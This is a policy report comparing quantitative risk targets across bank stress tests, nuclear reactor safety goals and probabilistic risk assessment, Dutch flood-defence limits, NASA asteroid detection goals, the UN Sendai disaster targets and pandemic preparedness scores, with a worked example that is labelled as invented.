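The Bank has started testing less familiar threats. Lyon (2026), in *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test*, described its first test of private markets, in which share prices fall by 35% while inflation and the Bank's interest rate both reach 7%. Some 46 firms volunteered. The exercise is meant to show how the firms' reactions would affect one another, so it has no pass mark. An adviser with no legal powers could run a similar exercise if it persuaded the right organisations to take part.

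The Bank will also include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyber attacks and disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A firm that does well will show that it can keep its services running, or restore them, after the attack in the Bank's scenario. But AI systems are improving so quickly that the scenario could soon be out of date.

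## Nuclear reactor safety goals: a target for accidents too rare to count

Since the 1980s, nuclear regulators have set figures for the yearly chance of a reactor accident they would accept, although only a handful of power reactors have ever had a serious accident. The Bank of England has never stated such a figure for banking crises. The nuclear figures are the closest existing model for the target that an adviser on extreme risks would lack.

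### From public risk to damaged reactors

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, set two goals for how much risk a nuclear power station may add to its neighbours' lives. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC staff report by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), explains them. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. The science did not require 0.1%, and many in the industry argued for 1%.

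Checking a plant against these goals directly would require estimating where the wind would carry radioactive material and how many people would get away in time, so the NRC uses two simpler measures. Core damage frequency is how often, on average, an accident would overheat the fuel badly enough to endanger the public if its radioactive material escaped. Large early release frequency is how often a lot of that material would escape before people nearby could get away. The usual benchmarks are 1 in 10,000 a year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 a year for a large early release. NRC staff have linked them to the 1986 goals with arithmetic roughly like this.

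| | Prompt death | Fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk from all other causes | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Goal (0.1% of that) | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Benchmark | Large early release: 1 in 100,000 | Core damage: 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that such an event kills a given person nearby | 3% | 0.4% |
| Resulting yearly risk | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 2.5 million |

A plant that meets both benchmarks should therefore meet both goals, with more room to spare on cancer.

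Core damage alone may harm very few people. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania and the 1986 Chernobyl accident both wrecked a reactor core, but Chernobyl released about two million times as much radioactive iodine, by Siu and colleagues' figures. The release at Chernobyl began almost at once, and evacuation started more than 10 hours later. At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011, evacuation began about nine hours before the first release. But more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and a safety goal based only on deaths gives almost no weight to their displacement.

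The 1986 statement has influenced decisions such as when to make existing plants install new safety equipment, though the NRC points out that it was not a regulation.

### Britain's two thresholds

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses British nuclear sites, divides risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The basic safety level separates unacceptable from tolerable risk, and the basic safety objective separates tolerable from broadly acceptable risk. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft of new guidance for inspectors, includes figures for both.

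| Yearly risk from accidents at a site | Basic safety level | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation kills a particular person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Radiation kills 100 or more people, immediately or eventually | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Neither threshold is legally binding. The operator's legal duty is to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means making an improvement unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An operator whose plant exceeds a basic safety level must show that it can't reasonably do more in the short term, and must have a plan to reduce the risk. If it can't do both, inspectors should consider shutting the plant down. This is much like comply-or-explain, except that the body judging the explanation can close the plant.

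The draft would rename the lower threshold the "regulatory focus level". ONR's *Consultation Document* (2026) explains that inspectors should not ask for further improvements below it and that operators should not treat it as a target. The accident figures above would stay the same, but ONR would raise several of the lower thresholds for radiation doses, one of them tenfold. It plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

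### How to calculate the chance of a meltdown

Reactor core melts are rare, but pumps and generators have failed thousands of times. Probabilistic risk assessment uses what engineers know about such parts to estimate how often the whole plant would fail. Reginald Farmer, a British safety engineer, proposed the general approach in 1967, and the NRC published the first comprehensive study applying it to nuclear power plants in 1975. The analysis has four steps.

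1. List the initiating events, such as a burst pipe, a fire or a power cut, and estimate how often each one happens.
2. Draw an event tree for each initiating event. The tree branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, and each path ends with the core either safe or damaged.
3. Draw a fault tree for each safety system, working backwards from its failure to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it.
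4. Multiply the probabilities along each path, then add up all the paths that end in damage.

Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years. Two diesel generators should then start. If neither does, a steam-driven pump can cool the core for several hours while engineers restore power. If the pump also fails, they have much less time.

In the fault tree, the generators can both fail in two ways. Each one fails to start 2% of the time, so both fail by coincidence 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02). A shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, stops both another 0.1% of the time, for a total of 0.14%. These numbers and the ones below are invented to show how the method works.

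| Generators | Steam pump | Power back in time? | Core | Times per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one starts (99.86%) | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 49,930 |
| Both fail (0.14%) | Works (95%) | Yes (90%) | Safe | 59.85 |
| Both fail (0.14%) | Works (95%) | No (10%) | Damaged | 6.65 |
| Both fail (0.14%) | Fails (5%) | Yes (50%) | Safe | 1.75 |
| Both fail (0.14%) | Fails (5%) | No (50%) | Damaged | 1.75 |

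Together, the two damaging paths lead to core damage 8.4 times per million years, or about a 1 in 120,000 chance each year. That is 8% of the NRC's benchmark for core damage. It covers only one initiating event, and a real assessment adds up thousands of paths.

The same tree can help engineers choose between repairs. Halving the chance of a shared generator failure would reduce core damage from 8.4 to 5.4 per million years, while a steam pump that never failed would only reduce it to 7.0. Improving the generators would still be the better choice if the grid failed twice as often as the analysts assumed, because every figure would double.

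### Calculated and observed accident rates

Siu and colleagues collected core damage frequencies calculated for 61 American reactors, mostly since 2008. The frequencies ranged from about 4 to 100 per million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The average was about 50, or one accident per 20,000 reactor-years.

The accident record looks much worse. After Fukushima, several researchers, including Cochran, Kaiser, and Lelieveld and colleagues, divided past accidents by reactor-years. The report compares their results.

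| Study | What it counted | Accidents | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011) | Core damage at any reactor ever connected to a grid, including early experimental ones | 11 | 1,300 |
| Cochran (2012) | A shorter list, without the doubtful cases | 6 | 2,600 |
| Lelieveld and colleagues (2012) | Accidents at the top of the international severity scale, with Fukushima as three | 4 | 3,600, adjusted to 5,000 |
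| Kaiser (2012) | Accidents in the top three levels of the scale, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 5,000 |

Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. So the record suggests a rate between 4 and 15 times higher than the American calculations, depending on which reactors and accidents the researcher includes. Cochran also counted only reactors with the same types of containment as those at Fukushima, and got an even higher rate of one accident per 630 reactor-years.

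The gap is less serious than it looks. If every reactor in history had been as safe as the current American average, we would expect 0.75 accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, and three or more independent accidents would happen by chance about 4% of the time. But most of those reactor-years came from older plants. American operators' calculations in the mid-1990s averaged about one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, and at that rate three or more would happen 19% of the time. Counting Fukushima's three meltdowns separately makes chance a much less plausible explanation, but one tsunami caused all three, so they weren't independent.

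Siu and colleagues object that the counts make no distinction between a Soviet reactor from the 1980s and a modern American one, and don't account for what operators have learned since. Rose and Sweeting, however, looked for signs that accidents had become rarer as operators gained experience and found little or none, depending on the database. They used lists from the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency does not publish one. Their test could easily have missed a real improvement, though, because there have been so few accidents.

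Other researchers get more data by counting lesser accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, ranked events by their cost in dollars, which gave them more than three times as many accidents as studies that used only the severity scale. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, concluded that calculations underestimate the frequency of events costing more than $1 billion by a factor of about 100. That error is serious for investors and insurers, but it is weaker evidence about the risk to the public, because an accident can ruin an expensive reactor without harming anyone outside.

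The record can't test the claims for the newest designs. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, by the campaign group WISE International, quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana's criticism of the French company Areva, which estimated one core-damage accident per 1.6 million reactor-years for its EPR reactor. By the rule for rare events, confirming that rate would take about 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident, or 12,000 years if all of the world's 400 or so reactors were EPRs.

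### What the calculations leave out

Critics say that risk assessments underestimate common causes, such as the tsunami that disabled cooling at three Fukushima reactors. For the invented plant above, analysts who forgot about shared generator failures would have calculated 2.4 accidents per million years instead of 8.4. If once in 10,000 years a flood also cuts off the grid, disables the generators and the pump, and keeps repair crews away, that adds 100 accidents per million years, about 12 times the total in the table.

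Organisational failures are harder to put in a fault tree than mechanical ones, because analysts can estimate how often a valve sticks but have no comparable data on how often managers put off acting on a warning. In 2008, for example, engineers at TEPCO, which owned the Fukushima plant, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres there, far above the plant's defences. Managers asked for more research instead of building a higher wall.

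Some accidents are missing from risk estimates because nobody has thought of them or taken them seriously. The NRC's 1975 study gave fire only cursory attention. Analysts developed detailed fire models after a serious fire that year at Browns Ferry in Alabama. Later, French analysts found that a reactor shut down for maintenance could sometimes be about as dangerous as one at full power. The American figures above still cover only reactors that are generating power.

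The results also depend on who does the calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry, compared two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that an accident was 13 times more likely at one than at the other, then revised the ratio to two. This makes gaming hard to detect, because an operator can lower its calculated risk by changing the model instead of the plant. The calculated chance of core damage somewhere in the United States fell from about 1% a year in the mid-1990s to 0.5%. Siu and colleagues attribute the fall to both safer plants and better models, but don't say how much each contributed.

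Defenders of the calculations accept that the figures are uncertain, often by a factor of ten or more, even before allowing for anything the analysts left out. They mainly argue that a regulator can still use the calculations to find weaknesses and compare designs. The NRC's 1975 study found that a break in a small pipe could be a greater danger than the break in a large pipe that plants had to be designed to survive. Later assessments drew attention to the loss of all electrical power, and in 1988 the NRC required plants to be able to survive such a loss for a set time.

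The report began as a reply to critics, so it naturally favours the method, but Fukushima supports its view on this point. The tsunami destroyed the reactors mainly by cutting off their power, a weakness that analysts had identified decades earlier. The method seems better at finding how a plant could fail than at estimating how often something will make it fail. Even then, a ranking covers only the initiating events that analysts have listed, so if they leave out tsunamis, the recommended improvements won't include a higher sea wall.

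Regulators have kept the method despite its record. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency uses calculated accident frequencies to compare successive generations of reactors. Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues note that after Fukushima, Japan's regulator required operators to carry out a probabilistic risk assessment every five years and publish it.

### Politicians and the limits

Some politicians and advisers think nuclear regulators have become too cautious. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, written by a taskforce, argued that the government should define what risk is tolerable, rather than individual regulators. This resembles Tucker's proposal that elected politicians set the standard of resilience for banks. In a statement to Parliament, ministers promised an independent panel to review how the nuclear sector interprets tolerable risk. *UK government issues comprehensive reforms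 on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, gave the panel's deadline as June 2026. ONR was still waiting for the findings in late July and intends to update its thresholds when it has them.

President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules in May 2025. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let companies build reactors in more densely populated areas if a comparison of risks and benefits to society justified it. Operators could also use risk calculations to show that a change to a plant would increase the likelihood of accidents no more than minimally. The NRC expects the whole package to save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion.

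Using risk calculations to relax rules can be reasonable. The NRC had already dropped some requirements for controlling explosive gas because assessments showed that they would not help in the accidents that mattered most. But when an operator produces the risk estimate and has a financial interest in a low one, the regulator needs enough expertise to check the model.

### Why operators take the numbers seriously

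Analysts can check many of the inputs to the final probability against experience, though not the probability itself. A reactor's drawings show every pipe and pump, and its parts fail often enough to provide data. Siu and colleagues report that the component failure rates used in risk assessments generally agreed with operating records. For whole safety systems, the estimates were reasonably consistent for four of the five types compared, and there was too little data to judge the fifth.

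New designs have less of this evidence. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that applicants under the new American rule may assess risk by a different systematic method instead of a probabilistic one.

The regulator's legal power matters at least as much as the data. Nobody can operate a British nuclear power station without a licence. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence. One requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe. ONR does not have to prove that a plant is dangerous, because the operator has to justify running it. For example, EDF Energy wanted permission to build a proposed British version of the EPR, so its *Review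 of PSA Results*, part of the safety report, compares the reactor's calculated risks with ONR's basic safety objectives.

Unlike ONR, an adviser on extreme risks would have no licence to withhold if the government's pandemic plans were inadequate. It also would not be assessing a known machine, since the next pandemic virus may not exist yet, AI systems change every few months, and the risk of nuclear war depends partly on what a few leaders would do in a crisis. A regulator with power over AI companies could be closer to ONR's position, and some people have proposed similar risk limits for AI.

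The adviser would have data on some of the parts, such as how often hospital generators fail to start, how many masks in a stockpile are out of date, and how long a laboratory takes to develop a test. An event tree built from such data could show which failure would do the most damage once an outbreak had begun, but it would not give a credible probability of a catastrophe.

Parliament could also copy the nuclear operator's duty to write a safety case. The law could require the lead department for each risk to list what has to work in an emergency, with evidence that it will, and then have the adviser review it. A health department that relied on a stockpile would have to show that the masks were in date and that lorries could deliver them in time. If the evidence was poor, the adviser could say so publicly and in detail, without having to estimate the chance of a pandemic. But ministers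 could ignore the criticism, whereas a nuclear operator with an inadequate safety case may have to shut its reactor.

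## Floods, asteroids and disaster losses: three forms of risk-reduction target

Because floods and asteroids have no operator whose licence a regulator could threaten to withdraw, governments have set targets for themselves. The Netherlands sets a maximum yearly probability of failure for each of its flood defences. The United States aims to find 90% of large near-Earth asteroids, and the members of the United Nations have promised to reduce deaths and losses from disasters.

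### Dutch flood defences: a legal probability for every dike

In 1953 a North Sea storm killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. About 9 million people now live in areas that could flood, behind some 3,500 km of dikes, dunes, dams and storm barriers. The law divides these defences into 237 sections and sets a limit on the yearly probability that each will fail. Most sections also have a stricter warning value, at which the dike's manager should start preparing repairs. Every section must meet its limit by 2050.

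The *Wet van 2 november 2016 tot wijziging van de Waterwet* (2016), which introduced the limits, bases them on one principle, that nobody's chance of dying in a flood should exceed 1 in 100,000 a year. Dutch politicians have therefore said publicly what risk of death they accept, which British ministers avoid doing.

Slootjes and van der Most (2016), in *Achtergronden bij de normering van de primaire waterkeringen in Nederland*, explain how engineers turned that principle into a limit for each section. They started from a simple formula:

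yearly risk of dying = probability of a flood × share of people who have not left × share of those people who die

They also worked out how much protection would be worth its cost, valuing each death at €6.7 million, and kept whichever requirement was stricter. For six sections where the result looked lenient given how many people a flood could kill, they made the limit one step stricter.

The dike on Terschelling, an island off the north coast, is a good example because its limit depends almost entirely on the formula. The figures come from *Factsheets normering primaire waterkeringen* (Slootjes and Wagenaar, 2016).

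1. The risk of death must be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year.
2. Officials agreed to assume that nobody would leave the island before the flood, so 100% of residents are still there.
3. In the most dangerous neighbourhood, 0.7% of them would die.
4. Dividing 1/100,000 by 0.007 gives a maximum flood probability of 1 in 700 a year.
5. Costs and benefits alone would justify a limit of only 1 in 100, because a flood would kill about 7 people and do about €190 million of damage.
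6. The law uses fixed steps of 1 in 100, 1 in 300, 1 in 1,000 and so on. The nearest step to 1 in 700 is 1 in 1,000, so that is the legal limit.

If the dike just meets its limit, someone in the most dangerous neighbourhood has about a 1 in 143,000 chance each year of dying in a flood.

The limit depends heavily on the assumptions. If half the islanders could leave in time, it would be 1 in 350, which rounds to the 1 in 300 step. Rounding can also weaken the protection. For the dunes on the neighbouring island of Ameland, the formula gives 1 in 500 but the law sets 1 in 300, which by the same figures would allow a risk of death of 1 in 60,000. A warning value of 1 in 1,000 makes up for this if the manager acts on it.

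Politics affected some limits too. New flood simulations suggested that a limit of 1 in 300 would be enough for Terschelling's dunes. The law sets it at 1 in 3,000 because officials had used an older figure throughout their talks with local authorities. The stricter limit makes no practical difference, since the dunes are much stronger than either limit requires.

The Dutch government has not reopened the limits every time the science changes. *Veranderingen in inzichten en gegevens gerelateerd aan de normering* (2024), a review by the research institute Deltares, found that correcting the calculations would loosen the limits for some sections. But officials planned to consider changing a limit only if the result moved by a factor of three or more. *Advies aan DGWB inzake evaluatie normen primaire waterkeringen*, by the flood-expert network Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid, broadly supported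 this approach. British fiscal rules have had no such protection against frequent revision.

### The 62% of sections that fall short

Confirming a limit of 1 in 1,000 by observation would take about 3,000 years without a flood. Engineers calculate the probability instead, much as nuclear analysts do for reactors. The managers, mostly regional water boards, must assess their own defences at least every 12 years, and a national inspectorate checks that they follow the rules. The latest results, for the end of 2022, appear in the Inspectie Leefomgeving en Transport's *Landelijk beeld van de staat van de primaire waterkeringen* (2023).

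| Grade | Meaning | Share of sections |
|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | Meets the limit and the warning value | 28% |
| B | Meets the limit but not the warning value | 10% |
| C | Misses the limit | 36% |
| D | Misses the limit by a wide margin | 26% |

Overall, 38% of sections met the legal standard and 62% did not. The failure rate overstates the danger, because the limits allow for the population, economy and climate expected in 2050, and because one weak point can fail a section tens of kilometres long. The tools could not produce exact probabilities, so the grades show only roughly how far each section is from the limit. The inspectorate says defences often prove stronger than expected when engineers refine their calculations.

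Some of the calculated probabilities were so large that the experts studied them separately, in Expertise Netwerk Waterveiligheid's *Analyse grote overstromingskansen LBO-1*. Very high estimates can at least be checked against experience. A dike with a 10% chance of failing each year would have a 65% chance of failing within a decade, so if several such dikes all survive that long, the model is probably too pessimistic.

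A nuclear operator wants its calculated risk to be low, but a water board can get money from the national programme to strengthen a dike only if an approved assessment shows that the dike is too weak. The board therefore has less reason to hide a dike's weakness and possibly some reason to exaggerate it, though the water boards together pay half the cost of the programme.

The same defences look much better on a different measure. According to Deltaprogramma, the national programme for flood protection and water supply, 80% of people already had the basic protection of 1 in 100,000 in 2020. A section can miss its own limit and still provide the basic protection, because many limits are stricter to protect the economy. But the programme expects the share to reach only 83% by 2030, a gain of three percentage points in ten years, which would leave 17 points to gain in the next 20.

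The *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2023), a letter the minister sent to parliament within six months of the inspectorate's report, estimated that nearly 2,000 km of defences needed work, up from about 1,500 km. The work would cost around €24 billion up to 2050, though it could easily be €16 billion or €33 billion. The government and the water boards had planned to contribute €12.6 billion.

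### The Delta Commissioner

The Delta Commissioner, currently Co Verdaas, leads the national programme and is formally independent. By law, the commissioner proposes each year what the country should do about flooding, water shortages and climate change. The Dutch cabinet (2025) sent what was then the latest proposal to parliament with a letter explaining how it would use the advice.

The commissioner leads the programme on which he reports, whereas in Britain the Climate Change Committee judges a programme that ministers run. Leading the programme probably gives him better information and more influence over the water boards and ministries, but severe criticism of it would partly be criticism of himself.

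The Dutch delta commissioner still says that spending on water must rise from about 1% of GDP, or just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2% (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*). The Delta Programme's latest six-yearly review also concludes that the country must do more (Deltaprogramma, 2026).

The government and the water boards have added some money to keep up the pace of dike strengthening. But the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management told MPs that a decision on any further money to meet the 2050 deadline would come in 2030. So a legal limit, a publicly known shortfall and an independent commissioner have not been enough to secure the full budget, although nobody in the government disputes the shortfall.

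### Counting asteroids that nobody has seen

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that pass close to the Earth's orbit. An object more than a kilometre wide could do damage around the world, and one more than 140 metres wide could destroy a city. In 1998 NASA, the US space agency, committed to finding 90% of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years. In 2005 Congress ordered it to find 90% of those more than 140 metres wide by 2020.

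To know whether they have found 90%, astronomers need to estimate how many objects exist. One way is to check how many of the asteroids found by a new survey are already in the catalogue. Suppose the catalogue has 900 asteroids, and a new telescope scans the sky without using the catalogue and finds 300. If 270 of those are already listed, the catalogue probably contains about 90% of all the asteroids, so the total is about 1,000.

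That would be too optimistic if both surveys found the same easy asteroids and missed the same difficult ones. Astronomers therefore simulate a population of asteroids, work out which ones their telescopes would have seen, and adjust the population until the simulated discoveries match the real ones.

An asteroid's size is also uncertain, because an ordinary telescope measures reflected sunlight, and a small bright asteroid can look the same as a large dark one. An object that astronomers would normally put at 140 metres could be about 85 metres wide if its surface is very bright, or about 240 metres if it is very dark. An infrared telescope measures the heat an asteroid gives off, which depends much more on its size.

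NASA met the first goal around 2010, about two years late. In 2011 astronomers using its WISE infrared telescope estimated that there were 981 asteroids more than a kilometre wide, of which surveys had found 911, or 93%.

NASA missed the second goal by a wide margin. Freethink's *World's first asteroid-hunting spacecraft to launch in 2028* reported that NASA had found about 40% of the larger group after the deadline had passed. *NEO Surveyor, protecting Earth from dangerous asteroids*, by the Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration, now puts the figure at 43% of an estimated 25,000 asteroids, or about 10,750. The society expects that finding the roughly 11,750 more needed to reach 90% would take another 30 years at the present rate.

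### From a missed deadline to a space telescope

Congress set the 2005 goal without providing extra money to meet it. Scientists proposed an infrared space telescope for the job, but it had to compete with other planetary missions, and NASA repeatedly chose others. NASA judged the proposals mainly on their potential for scientific discovery, and a more complete catalogue of dangerous asteroids was less exciting scientifically than some of the competing missions.

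In 2019 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended an infrared space telescope as the best way to meet the goal. NASA then took the mission out of the competition and agreed to fund it as a matter of safety. Live Science reported in 2021 that the telescope, called NEO Surveyor, had moved into preliminary design, with a launch planned for 2026. A year later NASA proposed cutting the telescope's budget to help pay for other missions. Congress restored some of the money, but the planned launch slipped to 2028, with the mission expected to cost about $1.2 billion.

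The telescope is nearing completion. In October 2026 NASA (2026) said its sunshade was ready, and NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives a launch date of no earlier than September 2027. Mainzer (2023), who leads the mission, says the objective is to find most of the objects larger than 140 metres within five years. NASA designed the telescope to reach 90% within about a decade.

Congress's target clearly shaped the telescope, since the mission has the same size threshold and percentage. It is harder to show that missing the target led to the funding. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, which did more than any percentage target to make politicians take the danger seriously. But NASA's yearly budget for finding asteroids had already grown from $4 million in 2009 to about $20 million in 2012, and it reached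 $40 million in 2014.

The Chelyabinsk asteroid was also far too small for the target to cover, so a programme designed only in response to it might have looked quite different. Most plausibly, the target gave the telescope's supporters an argument they could repeat for 14 years, and Chelyabinsk and the National Academies made NASA more willing to listen. That history is not very encouraging for an adviser who hopes to embarrass a government into acting within one parliament.

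### What finding an asteroid achieves

Adding an asteroid to the catalogue does not change its path, but it usually shows that the object will not hit the Earth for at least a century. In the rare case where it might, people have time to act. In 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing its DART spacecraft into it, so deflection is a realistic option.

The share of asteroids found can be converted into a risk of impact. Objects above 140 metres hit the Earth about once every 20,000 years on average. If the 43% already catalogued are safe for now, the chance of an impact by one of the rest is about 1 in 35,000 a year. If 90% were catalogued, it would be about 1 in 200,000. This assumes that the missing objects are no more dangerous than the others, which may be wrong, because some orbits are both hard to observe and likely to bring an asteroid close to the Earth.

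The percentage of objects found can change without any new discoveries. If astronomers lowered their estimate of the total from 25,000 to 20,000, the percentage would rise from 43% to 54%. A careful adviser would publish the number found as well as the percentage.

### The Sendai targets: averages of harm

In 2015 the members of the United Nations met in Sendai, Japan, and agreed on seven global targets for reducing disaster risk by 2030. The target for deaths compares the average yearly number of dead and missing per 100,000 people in 2020–2030 with the average in 2005–2015. For economic losses, governments estimate the cost of the homes, crops, roads and other property that disasters destroy, and the UN compares the total with world GDP. The members agreed to a "substantial" cut in deaths and a cut of unspecified size in losses, so there is no agreed threshold for failure.

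The UN Statistics Division's *Extended Report 2026 Goal 13* (2026) says that the death rate from disasters fell from 2.11 per 100,000 in 2005–2014 to 0.75 in the latest results. But the number of people affected by disasters has kept growing, and an earlier release from UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, put the increase at 71%. Better warnings may explain part of the difference, because they can help people escape a cyclone but can't move their homes out of its path. UNDRR's *Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction 2015-2030* (2025) reports that warning systems now cover more than twice as many countries as before.

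The baseline is less certain than it appears, because the UN has published at least three different death rates for 2005–2014. The earliest is in a report that WFUNA's *WIMUN NY26 GA2Uni Study Guide* (2025) reproduces.

| Results | Deaths per 100,000, 2005–2014 | Deaths per 100,000, latest ten years | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to 2021 | 1.77 | 0.84 | 53% |
| Data to 2023 | 1.62 | 0.82 | 49% |
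| 2026 report | 2.11 | 0.75 | 64% |

Measured against the lowest of the three baselines, 1.62, the latest fall would be 54% instead of 64%, so up to ten percentage points of the improvement may come from revisions to the baseline. The most likely explanation is innocent, namely that countries new to the reporting system add records of past disasters. The number of countries reporting has grown from 88 in 2018 to 176, according to UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Monitor data and analytics*. But governments supply and validate their own figures, and only 87 countries report on all seven targets.

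### How one event can swamp the average

The 2010 earthquake in Haiti killed about 220,000 people by the government's estimate, or 22,000 a year when averaged over a decade. A similar earthquake in the past decade would have added about 0.28 deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, raising the latest rate from 0.75 to 1.03. Ten years later it would drop out of the average, and the rate would fall by more than a quarter even if no country had done anything to reduce its risk.

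The choice of dates therefore matters a lot. The baseline decade includes the earthquakes in Haiti, Kashmir (2005) and Sichuan (2008), as well as Cyclone Nargis (2008). It begins six days after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004, which killed about 227,000 people. Starting the decade a year earlier would have raised the baseline and made later progress look even better.

Economic losses are as sensitive to extreme events as deaths are, but to different events. Cyclone Nargis killed about 138,000 people in Myanmar and caused roughly $4 billion in damage. The 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan killed fewer than 20,000 people and caused about $210 billion in damage, close to 0.3% of world GDP that year. A government could reduce its losses most cheaply by protecting expensive property, leaving poor people in cheap houses in danger.

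UNDRR excludes Covid-19, the largest event, from its results on deaths, although the Sendai agreement covers biological hazards. Countries have reported about 7 million Covid-19 deaths. Averaged over ten years, these would add about 9 deaths per 100,000 people to the annual rate of 0.75. The total would be more than four times the baseline, so the world would have missed the target.

Excluding Covid-19 is defensible, because including it would hide countries' progress on storms and floods. But a measure that omits the worst disaster of the period is of little use for judging preparation for extreme risks, so it would be better to publish figures with and without Covid-19.

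### Protection built, hazards found and harm suffered

The Dutch target measures protection built, the American one measures hazards found, and the Sendai targets measure harm suffered. People ultimately care about harm, but it can be a very poor guide to danger. Almost nobody has died in a Dutch flood since 1953, so the Netherlands would have scored nearly perfectly on flood deaths even in the year when 62% of its defences missed the legal limit.

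The difference also affects whether a government gets credit for its work or for its luck.

| Target | After a year of good work | After a year of good luck |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch flood defences | More sections meet their limits | No change |
| Asteroid survey | A larger share found | No change |
| Sendai deaths | Perhaps a slightly lower average, years later | A lower average |

A shortfall in protection or detection is also much easier to budget for. The Dutch government could measure the failing sections of its flood defences in kilometres and estimate the cost in euros, and NASA could design a telescope to find the asteroids it had not yet detected. A finance minister cannot work out what to buy from a rate of 0.75 deaths per 100,000. Similarly, the UK's proposed limit on classroom temperatures is easier to budget for than a target for heat deaths.

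But both governments knew in advance what they needed to build or look for. Dike engineers know where the water will come from, even if they argue about how high it will rise. Large asteroids hardly change in number over a human lifetime, so astronomers can eventually find nearly all of them. A catalogue of dangerous viruses could never be that complete, because new ones keep evolving and people may learn to make others.

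## Pandemic preparedness: scores, response times and exercises

Nobody can predict which virus will cause the next pandemic, so governments mostly measure how ready they are to deal with one. Two international scores measure what each country has in place, newer targets set deadlines for detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines, and many governments hold practice exercises. Covid-19 reached almost every country within months after one of the scores was published, which gave researchers an unusually good chance to check whether it was valid.

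### Two international scores

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the Joint External Evaluation. A country first grades its own health defences. A team of foreign experts then spends about a week checking them and agrees the final scores with local officials. WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025) describes a visit to Vanuatu by 11 experts, who covered 19 technical areas. In Pakistan the assessors scored 56 items, according to the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which helped with the evaluation. Each item gets a grade from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (capacity the country can sustain).

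Governments choose whether to take part. The UK volunteered for a five-day pilot of a similar assessment in June 2015, according to a report for the Global Health Security Agenda (2015), an international partnership. Countries must also grade themselves every year, as Razavi, Collins and colleagues explain in *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities*. In 2017 the UK gave itself 100% for laboratories, food safety and legislation, WHO records show. An adviser could make little use of either assessment, because the government does the annual grading itself, and for the other assessment it decides when the assessors come and has a say in the grades.

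The Global Health Security (GHS) Index assesses countries without needing their invitation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American security organisation, publishes it with academic and commercial partners. According to Rose, Paterra and colleagues in *Analysing COVID-19 outcomes in the context of the 2019 Global Health Security*, analysts scored 195 countries by answering 140 questions from public documents. The questions fall into six categories, each scored out of 100. The GHS Index's *United Kingdom* (2021) gives these results.

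| Category | UK, 2019 | UK, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 63.3 | 63.5 |
| Detection and reporting | 62.5 | 70.8 |
| Rapid response | 68.1 | 64.8 |
| Health system | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Compliance with international norms | 75.0 | 62.5 |
| Risk environment, such as political stability and inequality | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| Average of the six | 68.3 | 67.2 |

The UK ranked 7th in 2021. It ranked second in the world in the original 2019 edition, with a score of 77.9, before the publishers revised the questions and recalculated the old scores.

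Each category is in turn a plain average of several indicators. Rapid response, one of the six categories, has seven indicators, so each counts for 1/42 of the total. The UK dropped from 100 to 25 on one of them, trade and travel restrictions. Countries score higher on this indicator if they keep their borders open during outbreaks, so a government that closes its borders to a dangerous new virus looks less prepared. The UK had probably lost points by restricting travel during Covid-19. This 75-point fall takes 1.8 points off the total, which is more than the UK's whole decline between the two years.

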